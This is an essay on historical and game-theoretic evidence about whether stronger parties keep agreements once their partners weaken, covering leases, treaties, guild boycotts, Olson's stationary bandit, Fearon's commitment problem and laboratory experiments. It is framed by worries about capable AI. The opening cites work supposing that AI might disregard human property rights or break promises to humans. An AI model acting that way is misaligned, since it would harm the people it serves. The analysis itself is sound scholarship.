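# When Powerful Parties Kept or Broke Agreements With Weakening Partners: Historical Evidence and Its Bearing on AI

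## The question and how a historical case can answer it

Parties often make agreements because each needs something from the other or fears what the other could do. A king borrows from the only bankers who can finance his war, or a trading company rents land from a prince whose soldiers could expel it. Such agreements tend to outlast the conditions that produced them. The war ends or the soldiers disperse, and one side could now take what the other holds. What protects the weaker side's property once the stronger side no longer needs or fears its partner?

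In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined a species of rational creatures living among humans but too weak in body and mind ever to resist or make anyone feel their resentment. He thought humans would owe these creatures gentle treatment but not justice, and that the creatures would own things only by human permission. In his view, people keep the rules of property because the rules are useful to them, and the strong would gain nothing from rules that restrained them against such a neighbour. According to *Hume on Resentment*, he confines true society to rough equals. He also thought Europeans had been tempted to see themselves in this position toward the "Indians", and had thrown off justice and even humanity. But he wrote that although men everywhere have the bodily force to keep women without property if the men stand together, women are still commonly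 able to break up this confederacy and share in the rights of society. This suggests that superior force may count for less when it is divided among many people.

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers now ask the question with humanity as the weaker party. If AI systems do nearly all useful work, those systems and the governments that tax them may need little from people. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this situation to that of states that live on oil revenue and so have little reason to look after their citizens. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) mentions a harsher possibility, in which capable AI disregards human property rights and sets human incomes at will.

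Researchers have drawn opposite lessons from history. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of human extinction from AI, cites the treaty lands that Europeans took from Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist. Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* counters this kind of pessimism with Indian royal houses that kept their lands until 1948, and argues that conquerors seldom took everything. But the institute's paper acknowledges in a note that some European factions mostly kept their deals, and Assadi accepts that total expropriation in colonial Tasmania plausibly served the interests of those who carried it out. Trading examples will not settle the dispute, because each side can always find another.

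### The terms, in one invented case

Suppose a large kingdom leases a harbour from a small neighbouring republic for ninety-nine years, at 1,000 silver marks a year. The kingdom has the bigger army, but the republic has forty warships, which escort the kingdom's grain shipments and could also block them. Thirty years later the republic's ships have rotted, it cannot afford new ones, and the kingdom has its own navy.

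A party's *bargaining power* is what it can withhold from the other party, or inflict on it, if they reach no agreement. At the signing, the republic could withhold its escorts and its harbour, and could inflict a blockade. By the thirtieth year it can no longer do any of these things. It cannot even withhold the harbour, because the kingdom can sail in and use it without consent. The *stronger party* is the side that could, at the time in question, take what the other holds, and the *weaker party* is the side that could not stop it. Neither side fitted either label at the signing, but the kingdom is the stronger party in the thirtieth year, even if its army has not grown.

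The king can now profit in several ways. If he keeps using the harbour but stops paying, he commits a *breach*, which means he fails to do what an agreement in force requires. He may instead offer a new lease at 100 marks a year and station troops on the border while the republic decides. If the republic signs, that is *forced renegotiation*, in which the weaker party accepts worse terms under pressure to replace an existing agreement. This leaves a signed document in the archive and no violation, so a historian who counted only broken treaties would conclude that the king had kept his agreement.

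*Expropriation* means taking property without the owner's consent, with or without payment. It is total if the king annexes the whole republic and everything its citizens own, and partial if he seizes the customs house but leaves the fishermen their quays. It can happen without a breach, for example if he takes an island that no agreement mentioned. *Redress* means later returning property, paying compensation or apologizing for a breach, and it may come generations afterward from the king's descendants.

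The republic can also grow poor without suffering any of these things. Prices may rise tenfold while the rent stays at 1,000 marks, or merchants may come to prefer a deeper port up the coast. This is *lawful decline*, a loss that no agreement or right forbade. Lawyers still argue over where to draw the line between it and expropriation. UNCTAD's *Expropriation* (2012), a guide from the United Nations agency for trade and development, separates direct expropriation from indirect, in which the owner keeps the title but loses most of the benefit of owning the property. It also distinguishes indirect expropriation from legitimate regulation, for which a state owes nothing even when an investment suffers. A paper from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich market economies, treats the difficulty as one of how far a government may reduce the value of property for a legitimate public purpose before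 it has to pay. If the king closes the strait to foreign ships because of plague, and the harbour falls idle, whether this counts as expropriation depends largely on whether there was a plague.

### Four questions for every case

The political scientists George and Bennett, in *The Method of Structured, Focused Comparison*, describe a remedy for the trading of examples. The investigator first says what class of events the cases belong to, and then puts the same general questions to each of them. One aim of the method was to discourage decision-makers from relying on a single historical analogy. Another was to make case studies add up, because earlier ones had each gone their own way, often following whatever records lay to hand. Levy, in *Case Studies*, makes "what is this a case of?" a central question for any such study, since one episode can belong to many classes. The class here consists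 of agreements that the weaker side made while it had bargaining power and that were still supposed to protect it after the power had gone. Four questions fit that class:

1. What did the weaker side supply or threaten when the parties signed?
2. When did that end?
3. What else restrained the stronger side?
4. What became of the property?

The answer to the first question can rule out a case. According to Assadi, the colonists in Tasmania found no authorities they could have negotiated with. The Tasmanians then suffered a catastrophe, but we can't learn from it how long an agreement lasts, because the two sides had never made one.

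The second question matters because the order of events can rule out explanations. If the king stopped paying in the tenth year, when all forty ships were still afloat, the republic's weakness cannot be the reason. If he kept paying for fifty years after the last one sank, he had some reason other than the fleet, and the third question is what that reason was. He may have expected to need the republic again, thought it wrong to break his word, or faced *outside enforcement*, meaning punishment of a breach by courts, other trading partners, allies or voters rather than by the injured party.

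Foreign investment is a modern example. A mining company can bargain hard before it digs, but it loses leverage afterwards because it cannot move the mine. Economists call this an "obsolescing bargain". Sauvant and Wells write in *Obsolescence of the Obsolescing Bargain* that governments could once renegotiate such contracts easily, but that international investment agreements now protect investors who refuse to renegotiate. The company still cannot move the mine, but the answer to the third question has changed.

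For the weaker side's property, it matters how much that side lost, how long it held the rest, whether anyone paid for the loss, and whether redress came while the people who had suffered it were still alive. Classifying the agreement only as "kept" or "broken" would leave out these differences.

### What such cases can and cannot show

The most serious difficulty is how cases come to our attention. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, gave the standard demonstration, using research on economic development. Scholars had studied a few fast-growing countries, most often Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, and found that all five governments kept workers under tight control. Many concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with their growth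 between 1960 and 1982. Among the East Asian countries alone, repression appeared to account for more than half of the variation in growth. Across the developing world it accounted for about 7 per cent, and more repression went with slightly slower growth. Slow-growing countries had repressed their workers just as often, but the earlier scholars had not studied them.

It is easy to make the same mistake with broken treaties. Nearly all the famous ones involved a weakened partner, just as the fast growers all had compliant unions. To learn whether weakness makes betrayal more likely, one also needs to study weakened partners whose agreements held and partners who stayed strong but whose agreements were broken anyway.

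If broken agreements are more likely to be recorded than kept ones, history books will overstate how often stronger parties break agreements. Let *p* be the true share of agreements that stronger parties break, and suppose that a broken agreement is *k* times as likely to be recorded as a kept one. The broken share of recorded agreements is then *kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*). For example, if stronger parties break 20 per cent of agreements and *k* is 9, about 69 per cent of recorded agreements will be broken ones. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real value of *k*.

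It could even be below one, because some victims leave nobody to record what happened. Waldner and Smith, in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*, show that such missing cases can bias even a data set that includes every country in the world. They examine the belief that oil keeps autocrats in power. On the Arabian Peninsula, they argue, oil helped to decide which territories became sovereign countries, so a list of today's countries omits some of the territories needed for the comparison. Once they correct for this, the effect of oil on the survival of autocracies is negligible. The same worry applies to small states and old princely families, since those that still exist are easy to find and may have been lucky.

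Choosing cases at random does not help much when a study covers only a few. Seawright and Gerring (2008), in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, use computer simulations to illustrate the problem with very small random samples. If twenty of a hundred agreements were broken, a random sample of five would include no broken agreements about a third of the time.

Another difficulty is that the stronger party often wrote the records. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Jones v. Meehan* (1899) concerned land at the mouth of the Thief River in Minnesota, which a Chippewa chief named Moose Dung had reserved for himself in a treaty of 1863. The Court observed that American negotiators wrote such treaties in their own language, and that the Indians knew the terms only through an interpreter employed by the Americans. It concluded that judges must read a treaty as the Indians would naturally have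 understood it. But the Court itself quoted Moose Dung's words at the negotiations from a journal annexed to the American commissioner's report. Both Indian and white witnesses confirmed that account, a check that most older cases don't offer.

Later scholars add biases of their own. Historians' accounts of the same period differ, and Lustick (1996), in *History, Historiography, and Political Science*, warns that social scientists tend to favour the ones that agree with the theory they want to test. Møller (2020), in *Reading History Forward*, describes a related bias in which someone who knows the outcome picks out the evidence and causes that lead to it. The second of the four questions is especially vulnerable to this bias. A historian who knows that the king seized the harbour in the thirtieth year will be tempted to find that the fleet stopped mattering in the twenty-ninth. That date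 ought to come from evidence other than the seizure, such as muster rolls or dockyard accounts.

Even when the dates are good, several causes usually change at the same time. At the talks in 1863 the American commissioner said he did not "care anything about the mouth of Thieving River" and that Moose Dung could have it. By the mid-1890s a sawmill and a railway had made the land valuable, and two sets of leaseholders were ready to fight over it. In the same judgment the Court remarked that the tribes had grown less powerful and more dependent. The temptation to take such land therefore rose while the power to defend it fell, and we cannot tell from a single case how much each contributed. Ideas and administration can also change. Assadi blames the removal of the Cherokees from their treaty lands on racist ideology and on a government without enough police to keep settlers out, neither of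 which is the same as Cherokee weakness.

Every kind of evidence has some of these problems, but the problems differ from one kind to another. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on one another, shows what self-interested parties would do under stated assumptions, including whether they expect to deal with each other again, but not what anyone actually did. Laboratory experimenters can take power away from one player and keep everything else the same, which historians cannot do. The *Case Selection Module*, a teaching text on research methods, identifies the strength of this design as internal validity, meaning confidence that the cause produced the effect within the study. The result may not hold elsewhere, since the participants are whoever was willing or required to take part.

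Statistics on alliances, small states and treaties can count unremarkable cases of kept promises along with broken ones, which partly corrects the bias toward famous cases. *Just How Much of History Is Countable* (Carpenter 2023) reports critics' objection that wars and petitions are not samples drawn from a larger population. Case histories of the Māori, the Indian princes, the bankers of medieval kings and others don't provide such counts, but they can follow one bargain for decades and sometimes show what the stronger side's officials thought they were doing. Cross-cultural surveys of how societies treat old people who no longer produce cover a situation seldom found in treaties, in which everyone knows that the weaker side will not regain its strength.

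## What game theory predicts when one partner weakens

In the harbour example, no court can enforce the lease between the kingdom and the republic, so a king who keeps it must have some other reason. The reason game theorists have studied most is that the two sides will meet again. In a *repeated game*, the same parties deal with each other many times and can respond to past conduct. A king who stops paying rent saves the money immediately, but the republic can withhold its escorts in every later year.

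How much this threat matters to the king depends on his *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much he values a gain next year compared with the same gain today. At a discount factor of 0.9, 100 marks next year are worth 90 now, and 100 marks the year after are worth 81. The number is lower if he is impatient or doubts that there will be a next year.

### What repeated dealing can sustain

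The main result about repeated games is the *folk theorem*, which Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) state precisely in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. Each player has a reservation value, which is the lowest payoff the others can force on that player when the player responds as well as possible. Sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives everyone more than their reservation value, including cooperative outcomes. They follow an agreed plan, and if one player departs from it, the others hold that player to the reservation value for ever. A patient player would lose more from this punishment than the short-term gain from departing is worth.

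Punishing can hurt the punisher, who may prefer to let the offence pass, and an offender who knows this has little to fear. James Friedman avoided this problem in 1971 with a milder punishment. After a breach, the players go back to what they would do if they met only once, when neither could gain by acting differently alone. Carrying out that threat requires no sacrifice, but it supports fewer outcomes than harsher punishments do. Fudenberg and Maskin later showed that two patient players can use harsh punishments too, if both hurt each other as much as they can for a fixed number of periods and then return to the plan. A republic whose ships have rotted can no longer inflict its share of that harm.

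The theorem shows which outcomes patient parties can sustain but gives no reason to expect one over another. Rasmusen (1992) summarizes it as the claim that an infinitely repeated game has many equilibrium outcomes, meaning outcomes in which no player gains by changing course alone. A rent of 1,000 marks may be one and a rent of 100 marks another, so a kept lease and a forced renegotiation can both fit the theory.

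The stronger party can also lower the floor that the republic is guaranteed in any equilibrium. When the republic had forty warships, perhaps the worst the king could do was stop trading with it, which would still have left it its harbour and its fishing. Once his troops can land, he can take both. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, similarly argues that bargaining can produce a peaceful agreement that both sides accept but that leaves the weaker one worse off than if they had never met.

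### When keeping a deal pays

Suppose that the king decides at the end of each year, after the republic has supplied that year's services, whether to keep the lease or seize the harbour. Let *G* be his one-time gain from seizure, after the cost of the fighting. Let *c*₁ be what the partnership will be worth to him next year once he has paid the rent, *c*₂ what it will be worth the year after, and so on. He loses all of these if he seizes the harbour. With a discount factor *δ*, keeping the lease for good is at least as profitable as seizing the harbour now if

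*δc*₁ + *δ*²*c*₂ + *δ*³*c*₃ + … ≥ *G*.

The left side is today's value of all future dealings. If the partner contributes the same amount *c* every year, this equals *δc* / (1 − *δ*), or nine times the yearly contribution when the discount factor *δ* is 0.9.

Suppose the king would gain 20 from seizure. If his partner will always contribute 10 a year, their future dealings are worth 90 to him, and the lease is safe. Now suppose the contribution falls by 1 every year until it reaches 0. When it stands at 8, the king can still expect 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. After discounting, these are worth 6.3 + 4.86 + 3.65 + 2.62 + 1.77 + 1.06 + 0.48, or about 20.7, which is just enough to keep the lease safe. A year later, the remaining contributions are worth only 16.0, less than he would gain from seizure.

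| Contribution this year | Value of future dealings if it stays at this level | Value of future dealings if it falls by 1 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 31.4 |
| 9 | 81 | 25.9 |
| 8 | 72 | 20.7 |
| 7 | 63 | 16.0 |
| 5 | 45 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 27 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 18 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

So the deal fails the test while the republic still supplies 7 of its original 10. A partner who supplied only 3 a year, but always would, would be safer, because future dealings with it would be worth 27 to the king. The republic is in danger because the king expects its supply to keep falling. Applying this to a historical case means finding out when the stronger side began to expect its partner's decline, which may be years before the partner has nothing left to offer.

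The change can be abrupt. Fudenberg and Maskin illustrate this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. In their example, players with a discount factor below one half cheat in every period, but lasting cooperation becomes possible at exactly one half.

### How a deal unravels

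The figure of 20.7 is right only if the king keeps the lease in the later years, and we have just seen that he would not. What he does instead depends on the republic. Suppose it keeps supplying escorts whatever it expects him to do. The king then does best to keep the lease while the escorts are valuable enough and seize the harbour afterwards. Waiting a year loses him 2, because a gain of 20 next year is worth only 18 today, but it also brings him next year's contribution, which is worth nine-tenths as much today. He therefore waits until next year's contribution will be only 2, and seizes the harbour when the current one is 3. A historian would see the king break the lease when the republic had become nearly useless to him, although his promise had stopped being believable long before.

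A republic that sees this coming has no reason to supply anything in the final year, since the escorts cost it money and no longer bring it protection. But then the king gains nothing by waiting for that year, so he will seize the harbour a year earlier. The republic can foresee this too, so it withholds its escorts in that year as well. The same reasoning works back year by year to the start, when the republic could still supply 10. If both sides reason like this, and the king could seize the harbour in any year, they never cooperate, although honest dealing would have benefited both.

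The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* treats the best-known version of this argument as the "chainstore paradox", in which repeating a game does not matter. Yet Fudenberg and Maskin acknowledge that anecdotes and experiments suggest cooperation is likely when a game has many rounds, even if it has a fixed end. One explanation is that players are unsure of the other side's character. If there is a small chance that the king would keep his word even at a loss, a calculating king gains by acting as if he would, and the republic has a reason to keep supplying. But they also prove that even a tiny chance that a player is irrational can support any outcome the folk theorem allows, depending on the kind of irrationality assumed, so this doubt can explain cooperation afterwards but does little to help predict it.

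A case would count against the unravelling argument only if the weaker party clearly foresaw the seizure and kept supplying anyway. If a stronger party kept paying after its partner had nothing left to offer, and no one else gave it a reason to pay, that would count against the whole calculation.

### Outsiders who would withdraw

Suppose that merchants from other countries bring the king trade worth 3 a year, and that they would leave forever if he robbed the republic. Their future trade is worth 3 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 27 to him today. This is more than the 20 he could gain from seizure, so he keeps the lease even when the republic supplies nothing. The unravelling never starts, because seizure no longer pays in any year. Any outside trade worth more than about 2.2 a year would be enough. But this works only if the merchants learn of the breach, agree that it was one, and actually leave.

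Greif, Milgrom and Weingast studied this problem in a 1994 model of medieval merchant guilds, which also appears in the book chapter *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*. In the model, a ruler collects tolls from foreign merchants and protects them in return. When trade has grown to its most profitable volume, losing one merchant barely reduces the profit, so the ruler can cheat a few merchants at no future cost, even if they never come back. This is true however patient he is. It is still true if each victim warns a fixed number of friends, because the ruler still loses only a few merchants.

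The ruler's calculation changes if a guild can call all the merchants away when he cheats any of them. He then weighs the value of the average merchant instead of the last one. If the toll is *τ* and the cost of protection is *c*, both per unit of trade, he does at least as well by being honest as long as *c* ≤ *δ*(*τ* − *c*) / (1 − *δ*). At a discount factor of 0.9, protection may cost up to nine-tenths of the toll. The single merchant in this model resembles a partner with nothing left to supply, since the ruler would lose very little if that merchant alone stayed away.

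A boycott is hardest to hold together when it is working, because each remaining trader becomes more valuable to the ruler as trade shrinks, and the ruler can then make believable offers to anyone who abandons the boycott. The history of Bruges fits this account well. In 1280 the German merchants there, along with most of the other foreigners, moved their trade to Aardenburg in protest at abuses. After two years of negotiation they returned under a new agreement. Bruges then respected the rights of the well-organised Italians and Spaniards but ignored its agreement with the Germans, whose local organisation had no power over German traders elsewhere. In 1284 German towns imposed an embargo on Norway, and when merchants from Bremen refused to join, the other towns shut them out of all the German trading stations abroad. By 1307 the Germans could boycott Bruges on their own, and afterwards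 the city kept its charters with them.

Economists disagree about what held such boycotts together. In the guild model, guilds needed some way to punish members who traded despite a boycott, but *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade* (von der Fehr and Harbord, 2011) argues that they needed only the ability to restrict their membership. Boycotts also did not always work. In 1340 the ruler of Tabriz, in Persia, confiscated the goods of many Genoese traders, and Genoa banned trade with the city. The boycott led him to send ambassadors four years later to promise compensation and good treatment. The Genoese came back, but the prospect of another boycott did not make him keep his promise. He failed to protect them, and robbers killed many of them and took goods worth a fortune.

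To punish a broken agreement, outsiders also need to know about it. Milgrom, North and Weingast show that a trader's reputation in a community can keep him honest even when any two members seldom meet. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2020), in *Sustaining Cooperation*, observe that the threat of exclusion is powerful in small groups, where people can see how others behave, but that people in larger groups know less about past conduct. Evidence against outside enforcement as an explanation would include a stronger party that robbed a weak partner in full view of its other partners and lost no business, or one that kept faith with a partner nobody else knew or cared about.

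### Support from people who will be weak themselves

Old people who can no longer work have little to offer the workers who support them, and can't be expected to repay them later. Paul Samuelson modeled this problem in 1958, using an economy where each new generation arrives before the last has gone. Banyár (2014) explains in *A modern nyugdíjrendszer kialakulásának két története*, a Hungarian study of how modern pensions arose, that in this model a market cannot provide properly for old age without money or a way to store goods, so people need a social contract instead. Weil (2008) writes in *Overlapping Generations* that the model made a lasting impression on economists because a market could go wrong in it without any of the usual distortions.

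Hammond (1975), in *Charity*, contrasted two reasons workers might keep to such a contract, altruism and "cooperative egoism". Suppose an egoistic worker gives up 3 to support an elder. Support in old age will be worth 10, but the worker values it at only 5 now because it is decades away. If the next generation supports only those who supported their own elders, the worker gives up 3 for something worth 5. The elder has no bargaining power, but receives support because younger people will judge the worker by whether the worker provided it.

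Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, proved a folk theorem for games of this kind. If players live long enough and their lives overlap for long enough, they can sustain approximately any outcome that benefits them all. Players who punish an offender need a reward, and in Kandori's construction they receive it after the offender has died and cannot share in it. Cremer (1986), in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, applies similar reasoning to organisations that outlive their members, and finds that those members will cooperate more than a model of a single encounter would predict.

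This arrangement requires people to know a great deal about the past. Suppose a worker refuses to feed an old miser who never fed his own elders. The next generation must know about the miser's past, or they will take the refusal for selfishness and punish the worker. To judge the miser fairly, they must also know whether his elders had deserved support, and so on back through the generations. *Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model* shows that even mild gaps in people's knowledge of the past can prevent support for the old if everyone follows a definite rule. If people sometimes decide at random, support can survive, but it disappears once their preferences vary slightly. Yoon (2001), in *An Anti-folk Theorem in Overlapping Generations Games with Limited Observability*, likewise finds that in some games cooperation fails when newcomers see only recent history.

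The mechanism has a more basic limit when applied to treaties. It restrains a stronger party only to the extent that the party expects to be weak one day, among people who will remember how it behaved. Every worker who lives long enough will be old, but a king does not expect to become a small republic. If workers who were about to emigrate for good, and would grow old among strangers, supported their elders as generously as the neighbours who stayed, that would be evidence against the mechanism.

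### A ruler's stake in what others produce

The republic might also keep its harbour by paying the king a tribute. About 2.2 a year for ever is worth 20 to him, as much as seizing the harbour. If the harbour earns more under the republic than it would under the king, the republic can pay the tribute and keep the difference. A self-interested stronger party is therefore more likely to force a renegotiation than to expropriate when it would waste part of what it took.

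Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, built a theory of government on the same idea, which Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, has since applied to AI. A roving bandit takes whatever he finds and moves on. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can take more in the long run through taxes, because people produce more when they keep part of what they produce. Olson says such a ruler has an "encompassing interest" in his territory. Suppose revenue is highest at a tax rate of one third. At that rate, one more dollar of tax would shrink the country's income by three dollars. The ruler would lose a third of that in revenue, which cancels the dollar he gained, so a ruler who cares only about his own revenue would not raise the rate further.

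A ruler's restraint depends on how long he expects to rule. According to Olson, a ruler who expects a short reign gains by confiscating any asset that will yield less in tax during that reign than it is worth. Suppose an estate is worth 100 and pays 5 a year in tax, ignoring discounting. A ruler who expects ten more years would collect 50 in tax, so he gains more by seizing the estate. One who expects thirty would collect 150, so he leaves it alone. Olson writes that no long unbroken line of absolute rulers has always respected their subjects' property.

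Under this argument, a ruler has much less reason to spare owners who have stopped producing. An estate that pays no tax is worth seizing however long the ruler expects to last, unless the seizure frightens other people. Olson thinks subjects who fear expropriation invest less, which lowers later tax revenue. So an idle owner is safe only while productive owners see his case as a precedent for their own. If they see him as a special case, for example because of his race or religion, the ruler can take his estate without scaring them.

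If secure rulers confiscated property as readily as rulers who expected to fall within the year, that would be evidence against Olson's account. It would also be hard to explain, on his account, why a ruler would spare unproductive owners even when seizing their property would not have made anyone else feel threatened.

### When the weaker side has already delivered

In the harbour example, the republic loses bargaining power because it has less and less to give. An investor can also lose bargaining power by giving nearly everything at the start, as a mining company does when it builds a mine it cannot move. The economist Raymond Vernon described this pattern, known as the obsolescing bargain, in 1971.

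Suppose a mine costs 100 to dig and then earns 15 a year after running costs. The government asks for a royalty of 3 a year. That leaves the company 12 a year, worth 108 at a discount factor of 0.9, so it digs. Once it has spent the 100, it cannot get the money back by leaving. The government can now raise the royalty to 14, and the company will stay, because 1 a year is better than nothing. A company that expects this will not dig, so the government will not get even its 3 a year.

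A government has reason not to worsen a mining company's terms if it wants a second mine or needs the company's engineers to run the first. If sunk investment explains why governments rewrite contracts, terms should worsen after the company has spent its money, and most of all where the company has nothing more to offer. The explanation would fail if governments rewrote contracts just as often before digging began. It would also fail if they left old contracts alone when they needed nothing more from the company and no treaty or outside party prevented them from changing the terms.

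### Fighting before the decline

A party that foresees its own decline can stop supplying or, more drastically, attack, as the republic could while it still has its fleet. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when war is destructive and some bargain would usually leave both sides better off. One answer is that states hide or exaggerate their strength. The other is the *commitment problem*, in which a party that is growing stronger cannot make a believable promise to keep today's terms later.

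Suppose that the two states dispute a stretch of coast that yields 10 a year for ever. Counting this year's yield, it is worth 100 today. A war would permanently settle who owns it and would cost each side 15. The republic has a 60 per cent chance of winning today, so a war is worth 60 − 15 = 45 to it and 40 − 15 = 25 to the kingdom. Both sides would prefer many ways of dividing the coast to fighting. But from next year the republic's chance of winning will be only 20 per cent, and a war will be worth only 20 − 15 = 5 to it. The kingdom will then have no reason to leave it more than 5. Even if the kingdom gives up all of this year's yield, peace is worth only 10 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5 to the republic. That is less than the 45 it expects from war today, so it attacks.

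A slow decline would not have this effect. If the republic's chance were going to fall only to 57 per cent, peace could be worth 10 + 0.9 × 42 = 47.8 to it, and it could accept terms.

Powell (2006) shows that the same basic mechanism operates when a state attacks to prevent its own decline, when it attacks because striking first brings an advantage, and when states bargain over something that will affect their later bargaining power. He illustrates the third case with Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938. A weakening party that trades a fortress for a promise has the same difficulty, because the fortress would have helped make the other side keep the promise.

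This account predicts that the declining side will start the war while the rising side tries to delay it. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018) points to important cases in which weak but rising states went to war, among them Germany and Japan in the Second World War. Commitment problems may still have caused other wars, but these states had some reason not to wait that the standard models leave out. It would also be evidence against the account if parties foresaw their own steep decline and could still have fought with bearable losses, but signed a treaty instead. If the treaty then held, they may have been right to think that something other than their own strength would protect them.

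## Laboratory experiments on promises when power shifts or the end is near

Fearon's explanation of why declining states attack is hard to test on real wars, because nobody can measure how much a past government cared about the future. Tingley, in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), avoided this problem by having students play Fearon's model as a game for money. Two groups played the same game with different chances that it would continue after each period, so a difference in their behaviour could be traced to that chance.

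### A partner who is about to weaken

In each period, two anonymous players divide a dollar. Player A proposes a split, and player B accepts or rejects it. If B rejects it, which represents war, each player pays 20 cents and a computer draws a winner, who takes the whole dollar in every period until the game ends. A's chance of winning the draw is 30 per cent in the first period and 70 per cent from the second period on. Both players know that B is about to weaken.

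The chance of another period, which serves as the discount factor, was 0.3 in one group and 0.7 in the other. At 0.7, fighting at once is worth $2.13 to B on average. If B accepts, A will need to offer only 24 cents in each later period, so B can expect a total of no more than $1.56, even if A gives up the entire first dollar. B should therefore fight no matter what A offers. At 0.3, the later periods matter much less. Fighting is worth 80 cents, and B should accept any first offer of 73 cents or more.

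Tingley recruited 72 students and assigned 36 to short games and 36 to long ones. They played eleven different opponents, then played them all again. Sessions took about an hour, and students earned an average of $17 in the short games and $24 in the long ones. The first time through, B rejected just over half of first offers in both groups. The second time, B rejected 51 per cent in the short games and 63 per cent in the long ones, a difference that chance could plausibly explain (p = 0.08). Among offers of 70 cents or more, B rejected 35 per cent in the short games and 61 per cent in the long ones, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

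These results support the direction of Fearon's prediction better than its exact numbers. Under his theory, B should have rejected every offer in the long games, but B accepted more than a third of first offers. In the short games of the second series, the average offer was only 63 cents, so B probably rejected many offers because they were too low.

A needless war in this game cost 20 cents. Larger stakes might make people calculate more carefully or make them too afraid to gamble on war. The players also could not sign anything or appeal to a court. Because Tingley's hypotheses were all about the first period, the experiment shows how a weakening party reacts to expected decline, but little about how generously the other side behaves once it has the advantage.

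### Partnerships with a known last round

According to the unravelling argument, two selfish players who know when their dealings will end should never cooperate. Selten and Stoecker (1986) tested this in *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames* with 35 first-year economics and business students in Bielefeld. Each student played 25 games of ten periods, believing that every game brought a new opponent. In each period, both players chose a high or low price. If both chose high, each earned 60 pfennigs, and if both chose low, each earned 10. If only one chose low, that player earned 145 and the other lost 50.

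The students learned to cooperate at first and cheat near the end. In the last five games, 96 per cent of pairs kept prices high for at least the first four periods, and usually until near the end, when one player undercut the other and neither returned to the high price. But students gradually planned to cheat earlier, with the average planned period falling from 9.2 in the thirteenth game to 7.4 in the twenty-fifth. Those whose opponent had cheated first tended to plan to cheat earlier in the next game. Students played only within small groups, and the groups came to differ, with one group's average falling to 5.5 while another's was still 9.0. Selten and Stoecker could not tell whether cooperation would have disappeared in a longer experiment.

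In some later experiments, players waited longer to cheat as they gained experience, which seemed to contradict the earlier findings. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, explained the conflict by reanalysing data on 340 subjects from five earlier studies and running a new experiment. Beginners often switch back and forth between cooperating and cheating. With practice, they settle on cooperating up to a chosen round and cheating from then on, which makes the early rounds more cooperative. But once most players have settled on such a plan, they begin to cheat in earlier rounds.

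In the new experiment, New York University undergraduates played 20 or 30 games and earned between $12.29 and $34.70. Each game lasted four or eight rounds. In each round, both players got 51 points if they both cooperated and 39 if they both cheated. A player who cheated a cooperator got 63 points and left the victim 22 when the temptation was small, or got 87 and left the victim 5 when it was large.

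Whether a player should start by cooperating depends on how likely the partner is to cooperate too. In the eight-round version with the small temptation, suppose that a partner either always cheats or cooperates until cheated. A player who also cooperates until cheated earns 408 points with the cooperative partner and 295 with the cheat. A player who always cheats earns 336 and 312. Cooperating therefore earns more on average if the chance of a cooperative partner is above 17/89, or about 19 per cent. The table gives this break-even chance for all four versions, along with how often the students cooperated.

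| Version | Break-even chance of a cooperative partner | First-round cooperation, games 1–15 | First-round cooperation, games 16–30 | Last-round cooperation, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large temptation, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Large temptation, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Small temptation, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Small temptation, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |

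The two versions with a break-even chance of 41 per cent produced similar first-round cooperation, although one lasted four rounds and the other eight. This suggests that a longer partnership encourages cooperation mainly because there is more to gain from it. If the main cause were the difficulty of reasoning back from a distant end, the eight-round version should have produced clearly more first-round cooperation.

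In the most cooperative version, the most common round for cooperation to break down, after the first, came about one round earlier for every ten games played. Embrey and colleagues also fitted a learning model to each student and simulated up to 1,000 games. In these simulations, first-round cooperation in the most cooperative version could stay above 80 per cent even after many games, though it was still slowly falling. In the other three versions, it soon dropped below 10 per cent.

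So the unravelling argument describes how players' behaviour changes with experience better than it describes how newcomers behave. Few rulers see thirty treaty partnerships through to the end, so most are closer to newcomers. An empire with many small neighbours might get that much practice, but each neighbour would get almost none. But these students decided alone, whereas a kingdom's ministers and merchants may want different things from the same lease. Both players also lose the power to retaliate in the last round, whereas only the republic loses it in the harbour example.

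### Supporting someone who cannot repay

In *Cooperation in An Overlapping Generations Experiment*, Offerman, Potters and Verbon (1998) tested whether Hammond's "cooperative egoism", helping the old in order to be helped later, works in practice. They arranged students in a line, and each chose once whether to support the player before them, after seeing all the earlier choices. There was a 90 per cent chance that another player would follow. Players earned 50 guilders if they both gave and received support, 30 if they did neither, 15 if they only gave it, and 70 if they only received it.

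Of the 77 students, 39 played without advice, and they gave support in only 5 of 31 choices, or 16 per cent. They also wrote down what they would do after any history of play. Although everyone could see the whole record, almost nobody thought of using it. Twenty-eight planned to refuse whatever had happened before, and only two came up with a plan that rewarded past support.

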